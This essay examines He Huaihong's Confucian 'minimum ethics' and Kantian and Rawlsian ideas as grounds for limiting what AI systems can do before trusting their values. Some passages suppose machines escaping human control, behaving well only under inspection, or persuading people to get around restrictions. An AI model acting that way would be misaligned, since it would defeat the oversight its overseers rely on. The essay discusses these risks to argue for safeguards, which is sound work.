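# Confucian and Western moral sources in He Huaihong's AI ethics

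## He Huaihong's argument for limiting what machines can do

He Huaihong (何怀宏; He is the family name) is a Chinese moral philosopher at Peking University who works with both Western liberal theory and the Confucian tradition. By the end of the 2010s he had also become interested in artificial intelligence (AI). People who want intelligent machines to be safe can try to give them good goals or values, so that they use their abilities well. They can also restrict the machines' abilities, so that even a machine with bad goals could do little harm. The moral philosophy He Huaihong wrote long before he turned to machines gives grounds for this second strategy, which puts limits on means.

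According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He*, He spent the 1980s mainly on Western philosophy and produced ten major translations, including John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (with others) and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Rawls and Nozick disagree sharply about how far a state may redistribute wealth, but both hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, even for a good result. From the 1990s He turned to ethical principles and Chinese history, and wrote *A Theory of Conscience* (良心论) and two books on the social history of China. According to a University of British Columbia page, he took his doctorate at Renmin University and leads the ethics group in his department at Peking University.

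He Huaihong was a fellow at the Berggruen Institute's China Center in 2019–2020, where his subjects included ethics in the high-tech era. The center had been holding workshops for Chinese philosophers and AI scientists since late 2017. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the participants discussed what ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between humans and machines, and which human values, if any, AI should have. Seventeen of them contributed to a Chinese volume that appeared in March 2020. He's essay is titled "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age" (回到轴心时代思考人工智能). The Axial Age is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BC, when Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers were active.

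### A few duties for everyone

He Huaihong's general position is known in English as minimum ethics (*dixian lunli*, 底线伦理), or sometimes "bottom-line ethics". On this view, morality begins with a few basic duties that bind everyone, whatever ideals they hold. The clearest example is the duty not to kill innocent people. It binds both a Buddhist monk and a committed revolutionary, though they have very different ideas of what a human life is for. The revolutionary cannot excuse a massacre by claiming it will lead to a better society.

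He defends duties of this sort in *New Principles*, which was first published as a Chinese article in 2012 and then as the opening chapter of his English book *Social Ethics in a Changing China* (2015). There he examines China's moral condition after a century of revolution and three decades of rapid growth. He lists contaminated food, corrupt officials and the case of Yueyue, a two-year-old who was run over by two vehicles in 2011 while passers-by ignored her. He denies that this amounts to moral collapse, because he agrees with Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, that all humans have a feeling of compassion. In his view, China lacks a public morality that fits the way people now live, and the old ideology, which came out of a theory of conquest, never gave the country the tools to build a lasting political order.

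He Huaihong appeals to psychology and history to answer the relativist objection that no moral principle holds for everyone. He argues that people recoil from some acts, such as killing innocents or indiscriminately harming other humans. The intuition that people need a basic social order to reduce their exposure to danger is also fairly universal. He finds these intuitions in every civilization, religion and legal code. He admits that they amount to "very limited, very primitive principles", but thinks foundations should be like that.

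The historical evidence is weaker than He suggests. Legal codes everywhere forbid some killing, but societies have disagreed for millennia about who counts as innocent, and many that punished murder also kept slaves or put prisoners of war to death. He grants that the details and forms of the shared rules vary. That leaves only a rule against indiscriminate killing and a preference for order over chaos. These are probably enough for the case of AI, because the outcomes people fear most from machines would break those rules however they are interpreted.

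He also divides an ethical system into normative principles, which govern conduct, institutions and policies, and beliefs about value, or what is worth pursuing. He holds that the principles matter more, and that modern societies in particular must attend to them first. For machines, this ranking may matter more than any single duty, because it means that people can forbid a kind of conduct before they have agreed on what is good.

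### People, things and machines

Most ethical thought deals with relations among humans, in which each side has duties and can hold the other to them. The human–thing relation covers how people stand towards everything that is not human, including animals, nature and tools. A farmer may have duties concerning an ox or a river, but neither has duties in return, and neither will ever take control of the farm. He Huaihong gives this relation its own rule among his new guides, which replace the traditional doctrine that ruler guides subject, father guides son and husband guides wife.

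Intelligent machines do not fit well into either category. People design, own and switch off a machine, as they do a tool, but it may also plan, converse and come to rival its makers, which ordinary tools cannot do. Treating it as a fellow human means relying on it to fulfil duties that nobody knows how to enforce against it, and granting it claims although nobody knows whether it can suffer. If people instead treat it as an ordinary tool, they assume that its owner controls it, which is uncertain when the machine is sufficiently capable. The human–machine relation therefore needs separate treatment.

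A little evidence suggests that people already experience the difference. Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese research on AI ethics, describes an experiment with Jiajia, a conversational robot from the University of Science and Technology of China. Participants clearly sensed that Jiajia was neither a person nor a thing. Chen Xiaoping, who heads the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, took this as a sign that a third kind of being may be emerging. The experiment is better evidence of the participants' feelings than of what the robot is, and other Chinese philosophers resist Chen's conclusion. Duan Weiwen, whom Hou also discusses, calls present AI a "pseudo-subject" because it imitates the functions of a subject without self-awareness or free will.

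An argument for limiting machines' capabilities can leave open the dispute over whether machines have inner lives, because the danger a machine poses depends on what it can do. Whether it has an inner life affects what people owe to it.

### The argument in four steps

When applied to machines, He Huaihong's principles, which he worked out for Chinese society, support the following argument. The argument is a reconstruction rather than a summary of his own case, and the numbering and wording are not his.

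1. Intelligent machines may come to surpass human control.
2. People cannot be sure of giving such machines good values.
3. Some of the losses that an uncontrolled machine could cause are irreversible.
4. Therefore people should limit what machines can do first, before they rely on the machines' values.

Many Chinese philosophers would object to the first premise. Bing Song, who edited the 2020 volume to which He contributed, reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many of them do not believe machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. In 2019, Chen similarly thought that rule by AI was implausible in the short term and that no firm evidence showed it must happen, though he added that people would have to face the risk in the long term.

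However, the premise is only that machines *may* escape control, so doubts about a forecast do not refute it. A machine could also escape control without being cleverer than people in general, for example by acting too fast for anyone to intervene or by running in too many places at once. Hou reports that in 2016 the philosopher Du Yanyong argued for restricting both the uses of AI and its level of intelligence, because he thought the technology would bring unforeseeable risks even if machines never overtook humans. By Du's reasoning, the case for limits holds even if the first premise is too strong.

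Wang Tian'en's 2020 work on AI as a threat to human existence supports the second premise. Wang sees theoretical and practical difficulties both in building moral rules into AI and in instilling human values in it. It is hard to say what values an individual should have, and harder to say which human values a machine should receive. Wang still hopes that a future superintelligent AI could help people solve the problem. This seems circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about values before they knew whether its own values were good.

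He Huaihong's ethics supports the second premise in one respect but also makes it harder to defend. He expects people in modern societies to hold different ideals, so any full set of values given to a machine would be somebody's values and not everybody's. But he also believes that everyone shares a few basic principles. If they do, the values to install are those shared principles, starting with the rule against killing innocents, and disagreement about the good life is no reason to give up on the machine's values.

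A defender of the premise has to doubt instead whether the installation would work. He Huaihong's *New Principles* offers support for this doubt by tracing moral principles to compassion and to a human psychology that revolts at certain acts. An engineer can write the rule against killing into a machine, but the rule would not have that psychology behind it, and nobody could count on the machine to follow it in a situation the engineer had not foreseen. Better engineering could weaken this claim about reliability, and the claim does not show that a machine with good values is impossible, but the argument only requires that people cannot be sure the installation has worked.

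A passage in the same chapter is suggestive for the third premise. He Huaihong quotes the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese collection of writings on statecraft, on the four virtues that hold up a state: ritual, rightness, integrity and the sense of shame. A state that loses one will totter but can be set straight. One that loses two is in danger but can be pulled back, and even an overthrown state can rise again. If all four go, the state is destroyed, and "what has been totally destroyed can never be restored". He is writing about public morality in China, but the same scale fits the harms that machines might do. A bank can correct a program that turns down the wrong loan applicants, and engineers can restart a power grid after an attack, but nobody could undo human extinction. He counts the preservation of the species among the principles that people have always recognised by intuition.

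The possibility of irreversible loss also undermines a common argument against slowing AI development. Chen holds that every new industry has early problems that only further development of the technology and the industry can remove, so slowing the industry merely delays the solution. Many technologies did become safer this way, but the argument assumes that someone survives each failure to learn from it, which would not be true in the worst cases under the third premise.

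The conclusion still does not follow from the three premises, because someone could accept all of them and doubt that limits on means would hold any better than good values. The argument also needs the assumption that people can impose and check limits more dependably than they can instil and check values. This is plausible in simple cases. An inspector can find out whether a machine controls a weapon or has a connection to the internet, but has to infer its goals from its behaviour, and a machine may behave well under inspection whether or not its goals are good. The assumption becomes less plausible as machines become more capable. A machine without hands can persuade a person to act for it, and one without network access may find a way to get it. This explains the word "first" in the conclusion, since limits are most dependable if people set them before a machine can work around them.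 Research on good values can continue under those limits.

### Which means to limit

He Huaihong's minimum duties apply most directly to violence. If killing innocents is the clearest wrong, then the power to kill is the first power people should withhold from a machine whose values they cannot vouch for. His remarks on government support the same conclusion. He writes that government is fundamentally unlike other institutions because it can compel people, so he insists on separating those who hold such power from those who do not. An armed machine would also hold some of that power, and nobody could hold it accountable the way citizens can, at least in principle, hold an official accountable.

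Limits could go further and confine each machine to a narrow task. Du's proposals amount to this, since he would restrict both what people use AI for and how intelligent they allow it to become. A program that only reads X-rays can make bad mistakes, but a hospital can test for them because they will all be about X-rays, whereas a program that can do nearly anything has failures that nobody has thought to test for. Keeping systems small would also help, since a fault in a local system does less damage than the same fault in one that a whole country depends on.

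An obvious objection to such limits is that they would remove what makes AI worth having. Fang Xudong raised it in 2020 against the philosopher JeeLoo Liu, who had proposed rules to keep a Confucian robot from stepping outside its assigned role. According to Hou's summary, Fang argued that engineers would then have to keep AI at a very low level of intelligence, making it a mere machine and no longer artificial intelligence. A supporter of limits could accept that description and be content with mere machines. The more serious concern is that people would forgo benefits, such as medicines that a less restricted system might have helped discover. Minimum ethics puts avoiding grave harm before pursuing good results, which favours the limits. But a patient who dies for lack of a drug also suffers an irreversible loss, and the more such losses the limits cause, the less that priority alone can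 decide the question.

The advice to keep machines specialised is also hard to follow now, because general-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out many kinds of task on a user's behalf, are already in wide use. Governments that followed it strictly would have to take away tools people depend on. Companies can still restrict access, for example by running a general system without letting it move money, change its own software or operate dangerous equipment. This is a weaker safeguard than building a system that lacks these abilities, because anyone who deploys the system carelessly can undo it.

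Even the limit on arming machines, which has the strongest moral support, has made slow progress. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since about 2014 without concluding a treaty. In He's ethics, the duty not to kill innocents holds whether or not states sign one. But a government may not comply with that duty if leaving its own machines unarmed while its rivals arm theirs makes it feel less safe. He writes in *New Principles* that morality must grow naturally but also needs institutions to protect it. A binding treaty on armed machines would provide that kind of protection.

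## Confucian sources: human-centred relations, moderation and the cardinal guides

Three Confucian ideas bear on the case for limiting machines: the virtue of humaneness, the ideal of moderation and the doctrine of the cardinal guides. He Huaihong adapted all three to modern China. He sets out most of his revisions in *New Principles*, which does not mention machines. In a later article he writes that advanced technology is developing faster than humans can control it, and in the title of his 2020 essay on AI he invites readers back to the age of Confucius. Readers have to infer the more specific applications to machines from his principles.

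### Ren and the human standpoint

*Ren* (仁) is the virtue of humaneness towards others, which many translators call "benevolence". When a student asked Confucius about it, part of his answer was a negative form of the golden rule: do not do to others what you would not want yourself. Mencius traced the virtue to compassion. In his best-known example, anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion before thinking of any reward. He held that this feeling is only the beginning of *ren* and that people have to cultivate it.

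The early Confucians did not extend *ren* equally to everything. According to the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, when his stables burned down he asked whether anyone was hurt but did not ask about the horses. Mencius held that a good person feels affection for kin, humaneness towards people in general and a more sparing kind of care for things, including animals and plants. He thought the difference between humans and beasts was slight and lay in the moral sense. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, ranked things by their capacities. Water and fire have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, animals have awareness but no sense of what is right, and humans have all of these. A capable machine has no place in this ranking, because it would have something like intelligence without life.

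He Huaihong follows Mencius in tracing morality to compassion, and he describes benevolence in practice as "treating people as people". But he wants the basic duties to hold equally between strangers, whereas the older ethics focused mostly on family and rulers. He derives this equality partly from the contrast with animals. In *New Principles* he quotes Mencius on the man without virtue ("what is there to choose between him and a brute?") and argues that the morally important difference is between people and other animals, not between one person and another.

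He concludes from the same contrast that only humans can be moral agents, since only they have consciousness and reason. This is why he judges machines from the human standpoint. If a machine does harm, the people who built or used it are responsible, because the machine has no duties to break.

The part of this claim about reason is weaker now that machines do much of what people used to count as reasoning. The feeling that Mencius described is a better way to distinguish humans from machines. Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (唐士其 and 庞珣, 2025), in *人工智能与国际关系学*, an article on AI and the study of international relations, argue that AI imitates both intelligent activity and expressions of *ren* but cannot experience either. They conclude that it is human-like but not human. This is hard to establish because nobody has a reliable test for inner experience. The case for limits can rest on the weaker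 claim that kind words from a machine trained to produce them are poor evidence of compassion.

Confucians did not rely on good feeling alone, even in people. Kang Zhongqian (康中乾, 2020), in *儒家三纲之道的伦理学本体论*, a study of how Confucians justified the three guides, explains that Confucius gave inherited ritual rules an inner basis in *ren* because rules that nobody accepts have no force. But someone acting entirely from his own will may choose to die for his ruler or to murder him and take the throne, so Confucian ethics also needed a standard outside the individual will. Kang is not writing about AI, but the parallel is close. Thinkers who were fairly optimistic about human nature still wanted external rules, so their tradition gives little reason to depend only on the values inside a machine.

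### Is Confucianism human-centred?

Bing Song denies that Confucianism puts humans at the centre. She points to the triad of heaven, earth and man, in which humans belong to nature and can flourish only by following its laws. The triad goes back to the *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic that both Confucians and Daoists drew on. Song concludes that because AI is not a natural development, people should guide it and sometimes suppress it out of respect for natural ways of life. But she also sees less cause for panic, because people have always lived alongside beings that surpass them in some ways. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars are considering AIs as possible companions or friends.

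Hans-Georg Moeller reads the early Confucians very differently. His article "Early Confucian 'Human Supremacy' and Its Daoist Critique" appeared in *Humanism, Post-Humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective* (2023), a special issue of *Asian Studies* edited by Jana Rošker. It examines stories in Daoist works, particularly the *Zhuangzi*, that challenge human supremacy and its social and moral consequences. In Moeller's view, the Daoist writers cared more about helping people live calmly and well than about replacing one doctrine with another.

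Song and Moeller can both be largely right, because "human-centred" can describe a view of the cosmos or a ranking of moral concern. The triad is good evidence that Confucians did not see humans as separate from nature and above it, and the story of the stables is good evidence that they put people before animals. Song's account also gives humans a special role, since only they can learn from nature and act to help heaven and earth flourish. She reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed of the Chinese philosophers, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. Gloria Luque-Moya, in the same special issue as Moeller, combines the two sides by presenting early Confucianism as a humanism that seeks harmony with nature.

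He Huaihong's argument depends on giving humans moral priority, but not on human supremacy over nature. He rejects that supremacy, writing that nature can exist without humanity but humanity cannot exist without nature, and that people should not try to conquer nature. But if people are to restrict machines for the sake of human survival, that survival has to matter more than the growth of machine intelligence. Someone who gave humans no priority might welcome a more capable successor.

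Song's appeal to natural ways of life would also justify some limits, but they would be odd ones, since a pacemaker is no more natural than an armed drone. People have reason to restrict the drone because it might kill people, and the moral ranking directly accounts for that reason.

A further difficulty arises from Xiang Shuchen's argument, in the same special issue, that Chinese metaphysics makes the line between human and non-human fluid. On the Confucian view, Xiang argues, people become fully human through acculturation, by taking part in shared symbolic practices. A robot that greeted guests and performed the ancestral rites might then seem to be becoming human. Li Jianhua (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, rejects this possibility, arguing that robots may participate in social life but that human relations and ethical order belong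 exclusively to mankind, even if there is super AI. He Huaihong's position is closer to Li's. Xiang's account does not clearly favour the robot either, since acculturation aims to form people who consider the needs of others, and a perfect performance of the rites would not show that the robot considered them.

### Moderation

*Zhongyong* (中庸), usually translated as "the mean", is the virtue of doing what is fitting and avoiding excess. Confucius said that one student's going too far was no better than another's falling short. The mean depends on the circumstances and is not the halfway point between two extremes. Mencius criticised a thinker who held to the middle without weighing the circumstances, because this was as rigid as holding to an extreme. Song similarly recalls that Mencius praised Confucius as a sage who acted as the time required.

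In *New Principles*, He Huaihong finds moderation in two of the traditional virtues, ritual and wisdom. He interprets ritual, as a personal virtue, as requiring self-restraint, especially limiting material desires, and compares it to the Greek virtue of temperance. He understands wisdom to include the ability to weigh considerations and find a middle way.

He Huaihong (2021) extends this concern with restraint to technology in *在人性的范围内* ("Within the limits of human nature"). He argues that people's ability to control things has far outgrown their ability to control themselves, and that the gravest danger they face may come from themselves. He calls endless progress in a single direction a modern myth, and blames it for pushing new technology beyond human control. He recommends cyclical improvement and constant rebalancing instead. He also argues that people should accept a basic universal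 morality that restrains their conduct, and turn from material desire towards spiritual growth. His summary of the article mentions neither AI nor *zhongyong*, so calling this a Confucian theory of AI would overstate the connection. But his own claim about control directly supports the premise that intelligent machines may escape their makers' control.

If human desire is the problem, self-cultivation is one remedy. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers recommend it because they believe people who are not ethically responsible themselves cannot create morally sound AI. People can also reduce the imbalance He Huaihong describes between their power and their character by limiting their power. Because character changes slowly and some AI systems improve within months, such limits would give self-cultivation time to catch up.

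The rule "be moderate" gives engineers very little guidance, because a company that wants to release a powerful system with some safeguards and a campaigner who wants to allow only simple systems can both claim to be moderate. Comparing a system's power with people's control over it is more useful, because people can apply the comparison to particular cases. Suppose a laboratory can build an agent that works alone for a week, but its staff can reliably check only a day of that work. By this standard the laboratory has gone too far, even if the agent has not yet done any harm. Someone still has to measure both power and control, and people will disagree about what counts as reliable checking.

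In *New Principles*, He Huaihong quotes an ancient rule that forbids fine nets in the ponds and allows axes into the forests only in the proper season. He cites it as an early example of care for nature. It also shows how moderation can become a definite limit on means. The ruler restricts the mesh of the nets, so that young fish escape and the stock recovers, rather than trying to make fishermen less greedy. The rule works because people know roughly how fish breed. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much capability in a machine is too much, so moderation can justify a limit but cannot determine where it should be.

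Moderation also counts against excessive limits. He Huaihong warns that the myth of progress has produced moral demands people cannot bear and technology they cannot control. A call to give up AI altogether might be such a demand. However, his path of constant rebalancing assumes that people can still turn back after a mistake, so it does not help against irreversible losses.

### From the three guides to the new guides

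The Chinese word for a guide in this sense, *gang* (纲), originally meant the main rope of a fishing net, which moves all the meshes when pulled. Confucius and Mencius discussed the relationships between ruler and subject, father and son, and husband and wife, but the doctrine of the three cardinal guides (*sangang*, 三纲) took shape later, under the Han dynasty (202 BC – AD 220).

The main architect of the cardinal guides was Dong Zhongshu, who advised Emperor Wu in the second century BC to promote Confucian learning and shut out rival schools. Kang describes how Dong connected the guides with heaven. Dong began with regular movements in nature, such as the alternation of the seasons and of *yin* and *yang*, the two complementary forces. He then gave these movements a moral meaning, in which heaven's height shows its dignity and the gifts it sends down show its *ren*. Finally, he credited heaven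 with a will of its own. Ruler, father and husband were *yang*, and subject, son and wife were *yin*, so the authority of the first three seemed part of nature. Kang finds this reasoning crude because it rests on analogies. More than a thousand years later, Zhu Xi gave the guides a more philosophical basis in *li* (理), the principle that he believed runs through everything.

He Huaihong abandons this cosmic hierarchy, saying that the ancient writers mistook the institutions of their time for eternal principles. In the published English of *New Principles*, the first of his new guides is "The people set guidelines for the government" (民为政纲). It binds officials, who must answer to the citizens, and so reverses the old relation between ruler and subject. The second, "rightness sets guidelines for human beings" (义为人纲), binds everyone equally and yields prohibitions on killing, stealing, lying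 and sexual violence. The third is "the living set guidelines for all things" (生为物纲). He leaves out father and husband because he wants to keep family relations apart from political ones.

He Huaihong explains the third guide as a principle of survival or coexistence. The Chinese word *sheng* (生) also means "life", so the English wording should not be read as saying that living creatures make the rules. The principle covers everything in the universe but binds only human beings, whom he makes responsible for looking after the rest. People should therefore treat things in a way that lets life continue.

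### A thing that is not alive

He Huaihong wrote the third guide with the natural environment in mind, so applying it to machines is an inference. The guide would cover a machine as a thing, but not as a living being. It would therefore restrict what people may do with machines without giving machines any claim of their own. People would judge a data centre or a robot by its effects on humans and other living beings, much as they judge a dam. If a machine threatened people, they could limit its abilities or switch it off, and the guide would give them no reason to hesitate for the machine's sake.

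Other philosophers have started from environmental ethics and reached different conclusions. Yang Tongjin (杨通进, 2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展*, describes moral progress as a widening of concern from the family to all humanity and then to animals, plants and nature as a whole. Yang thinks the ethics of robots continues this widening by including lifeless artefacts among the beings that deserve moral treatment and some social robots among those that can act morally. For He Huaihong, the standard for how people treat the non-human world is life, which a machine does not acquire by becoming more intelligent. A weakness of this view is that it would overlook any machine that could suffer without being alive.

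He adds a practical first step from the Confucian "rectification of names". Confucius taught that a ruler should act as a ruler and a father as a father, so that words match conduct. The modern version in *New Principles* is that officials should be officials, citizens should be citizens, people should be people and things should be things. He Huaihong explains the last item with the line "Treat things as things, and do not be enslaved to them" from the *Zhuangzi*. He is worried there about consumption, because people who cannot control their desire for goods end up serving those goods and damaging nature. Lu Jun (2025), in *物物而不物於物*, reads the same line as an early warning about alienation through AI. Someone who lets a chatbot make all his decisions would be an example.

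Rectifying names is harder for machines than for consumer goods. When a name no longer fits, He Huaihong allows people to change either the name or the reality it describes. If a machine began to act like a partner or a rival, those who follow Yang could stop calling it a thing. Supporters of limits would instead restrict the machine so that it remained a thing in practice. He Huaihong expects that changing the name will usually be better, which seems to favour Yang, but he also says that people should adapt reality to a name that history has validated. The two sides dispute whether "thing" is such a name for machines, so the rectification of names cannot settle the matter without his claim that only humans are moral agents.

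### Old words with new content

He Huaihong still calls his principles "guides" (*gang*), although he has removed the ruler, the father and the husband from them. He knows that many Chinese people regard the old doctrine as "the biggest obstacle to progress". But he argues that Confucian guides and virtues held Chinese civilisation together for centuries, and that more lasting principles lie beneath the outdated ones. In particular, the old code supported a basic social order that helped to protect human life. He appeals to the philosopher He Lin, who in 1940 called for finding "the new within the old". Chinese readers also understand the word *gang* to mean that a principle is fundamental.

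This defends the first guide quite well, since Confucians had long called the people the root of the country, though they did not give them a vote. It defends the third less well, because none of the old guides concerned animals, nature or tools. He Huaihong supports the new third guide with the *Book of Changes*, the Daoist philosopher Laozi and the ancient rules about nets and axes. The third guide, which matters most for machines, therefore owes more to other parts of the Chinese tradition than to the doctrine it is named after.

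He Huaihong does keep one element of the guides' old content, a "framework of control and subordination". When the subordinate is a person, with interests and rights, the framework needs the safeguards he builds into the first guide. It is easier to defend between people and machines, provided that machines have no interests of their own. Dong Zhongshu also thought that nature had fitted some parties to lead and others to follow, and he was wrong about wives and subjects. Anyone who now places machines permanently at the bottom needs better evidence than Dong's analogies, and should be willing to reconsider if that evidence changes.

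## Western sources: Kant, Rawls and Hans Jonas

He Huaihong also finds support in Western philosophy for ranking people above other things. In *New Principles* he writes that philosophers "from Kant to Rawls" see reason and the sense of justice as what distinguishes humans. Reason lets people order their own lives, and the sense of justice lets them order a society in which they can live together. He mentions the two philosophers only in passing there, though he knows Rawls's work well from translating it. He does not mention Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher of technology whose work comes closest to the case for limiting machines, so that parallel is one a reader may draw.

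### Kant: duties without exceptions

Immanuel Kant states the basic principle of morality in several versions in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The formula of universal law tells people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the policy behind an act, such as "I will make a false promise whenever I need money". To test a maxim, a person imagines that everyone follows it. Nobody would then believe such promises, so they would no longer bring in any money. Because the policy works only if most people do not follow it, Kant concludes that it is wrong.

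Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" leaves room for some ways of using people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, for example, but the driver has agreed to the trip for reasons of her own. A borrower who makes a false promise uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender has not agreed to what is really happening.

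He Huaihong's universal duties resemble Kant's in form, since they arise simply from being a person and allow no ranking of people. He Huaihong derives them from the golden rule, by way of the demand to treat people as people. Kant would have objected to this starting point, because he argues in a footnote to the *Groundwork* that a criminal could use the golden rule against the judge, who would not want to be punished either. He Huaihong can answer that he reads the rule as a demand for equal treatment, which a fair judge satisfies. The two also disagree about motive, since He Huaihong traces all morality to compassion, while Kant thought that helping others out of sympathy alone had no true moral worth.

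Kant's first formula gives a good argument against a race to build dangerous machines. Suppose a company's policy is to release systems it cannot control whenever a rival might otherwise get ahead. If every company did this, none would have the secure world in which it hopes to profit. However, the result depends on how the company describes its policy. "I will release a system once it has passed every test I know of" might pass Kant's test even if the tests the company knows of are poor.

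The formula of humanity clearly condemns someone who sends a machine to kill innocent people for political gain. It applies less clearly to a company whose product might kill people by accident, because the company does not use the victims for anything. Both formulas restrict what developers may do, but neither offers much reason to restrict a machine's abilities rather than give it good values.

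### A machine that reasons

The word "humanity" in Kant's formula is misleading, because he grounded dignity in rational nature. He thought that the moral law held for all rational beings and took seriously the possibility that some lived on other planets. In the *Groundwork* he calls rational beings "persons" and beings without reason "things", which have only relative worth. For Kant, dignity rests on autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. On this view, a machine with that capacity would be a person, and people who kept it as a tool would wrong it. The possibility of such a machine also raises a problem for He Huaihong's claim that only humankind has consciousness and reason, because the claim makes human priority depend on a fact that could change.

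He could reply that no machine will ever be autonomous. Tang and Pang locate human nature partly in free will and the uncertainty and possibility it brings. In *人与类人之间的道德前景*, an article on the moral prospects between humans and human-like machines, Tian Haiping (田海平, 2025) compares a machine's intentionality with a bat's. Intentionality is the way a mind is directed at something. Tian argues that AI lacks the standing of a subject and so cannot ultimately become more than the tool it began as.

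Kant supplied an image for this reply in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he rejected the idea that a being is free as long as the causes of its movements lie inside it. He called this the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps moving once wound up. An AI system whose training determines its answers looks rather like a turnspit. But Kant also held that human actions, considered as events in nature, are just as fully caused. He thought people must still regard themselves as free when they decide what to do, and he extended this to every rational being with a will. So tracing a machine's behaviour to its training cannot prove that the machine lacks autonomy.

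The reply is also hard to defend as a claim about all possible machines. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (王晓阳 and 马迅) argue in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, a paper on a society with more than one kind of intelligent being, that AI could in theory have features of consciousness. They rely on functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays, and on the thesis that different materials can realise the same state. If both are true, being made of silicon does not in itself prevent a machine from having these features. Many philosophers reject functionalism, and the argument does not show that any existing system is conscious, but He Huaihong cannot rule out machine consciousness by definition.

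His best reply is to grant that a rational, autonomous machine would have dignity but deny that dignity includes a right to unlimited power. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant allows the state to use force against someone who obstructs the freedom of others. People have full dignity and still may not keep private nuclear weapons, and a machine with dignity would have no better claim to them. Kant adds that others can force a person to act but not to adopt an end. On this view, restricting what such a machine can do would be more respectful than rewriting its values. Kant's ethics would then favour limiting the machine's means, even though its dignity seemed to count against such limits.

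Under this reply, people could no longer delete the machine because it had become inconvenient, and they would have to justify restricting it by the danger it posed, as they would for a human. He Huaihong would also have to stop treating human priority as settled by reason alone. These constraints apply only once the machine exists. Deciding not to build it wrongs nobody, which is a further reason to set limits early.

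### Rawls: agreement before ideals

Kant gives each person a test for his own conduct, while John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles should govern the main institutions of a society whose members want different things. A utilitarian first decides what is good, usually the satisfaction of desires, and then defines the right act or policy as the one that produces the most of it. Rawls instead puts principles of justice first and lets people pursue whatever they think good within them. He concludes that "interests requiring the violation of justice have no value". The pleasure a racist would get from excluding his neighbours therefore does not count at all, and no larger harm is needed to outweigh it.

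Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their wealth, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, and would then accept economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities were to the greatest benefit of the worst off. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he added the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people of different faiths and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons.

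*New Principles* has a similar structure. After his principles of conduct, He Huaihong lists five objects of belief, adapted from words that traditional households hung on the wall: heaven, earth, country, family and teacher. He says that people hold these beliefs in different forms and combinations, and that not everyone holds all five. The beliefs give no direct instructions, but they strengthen people's sense of duty. This is close to an overlapping consensus, but Rawls wanted principles that people could defend without appealing to any particular tradition, and He Huaihong's list is distinctly Chinese and includes love of country.

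The priority of the right resembles He Huaihong's ranking of principles above beliefs about value. Catholics, Confucians and atheists may never agree on which ideals a powerful machine should promote, but they can agree that it must not have the means to kill them.

The resemblance is imperfect because Rawls restricts what people may do and leaves their abilities alone. The law forbids a strong man to rob his neighbours but does not take away his strength. That is usually enough, since most citizens have a sense of justice and the police can deal with the rest. Taking away an ability in advance makes sense when nobody can trust the one who has it. The case for limiting a machine's abilities therefore depends on doubt about its values, and Rawls's principle gives no grounds for that doubt. Rawls permits the tolerant to restrict an intolerant sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably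 believe that their own security is in danger, so a bare possibility of danger would not be enough.

Rawls's method can also serve the rival strategy. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, suggested that an overlapping consensus or a veil of ignorance could help people choose fair principles for AI systems to follow. People with different ideals might then agree on values for machines as well as on limits. The priority of the right is compatible with either strategy, provided that others could accept whatever people impose on machines.

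### Machines outside the agreement

Rawls wrote his principles for free and equal citizens. He held that the capacity for a conception of the good and the capacity for a sense of justice are enough to entitle someone to equal justice. Animals fall outside the agreement, though he thought cruelty to them was wrong on other grounds. A machine without these capacities would also fall outside it. In *人工智能伦理治理范式*, a paper on how to govern AI, Xia Yonghong (夏永红) proposes "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition, in place of trying to align AI with human values. This would bring machines closer to inclusion. Rawls also understood society as cooperation for mutual advantage, but his kind of cooperation requires partners who keep to fair terms even when breaking them would benefit them, and nobody can yet be confident that a powerful machine would do so.

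Rawls's account of the duties that people owe one another carries over to AI ethics. A person behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether she owned shares in an AI company or lived in a village that its system might destroy, so she would have good reason not to let the company risk everyone's safety. Rawls also recognised natural duties, such as the duty not to injure others, which hold between people whatever institutions they share. He Huaihong uses the same term for what individuals owe each other, and he stresses duties to strangers. These duties bind a developer in one country whose machine endangers people in another, whereas principles made for a single society do not. Rawls's theory thus supports limits on machines as part of what people owe one another, but it leaves open what people might owe to machines.

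### Jonas: responsibility for the future

Hans Jonas centred his ethics on future people, who may be the most exposed to a permanent catastrophe but cannot take part in any actual agreement. A Jewish student of Martin Heidegger, he left Germany in 1933. He published his main work on ethics in German in 1979 and in English, as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984. In *约纳斯的责任概念辨析*, a study of his concept of responsibility, Zhang Rong and Li Xiying (张荣 and 李喜英, 2005) connect his ethics with Auschwitz, which they call the worst of the disasters he attributed to the rule of technology.

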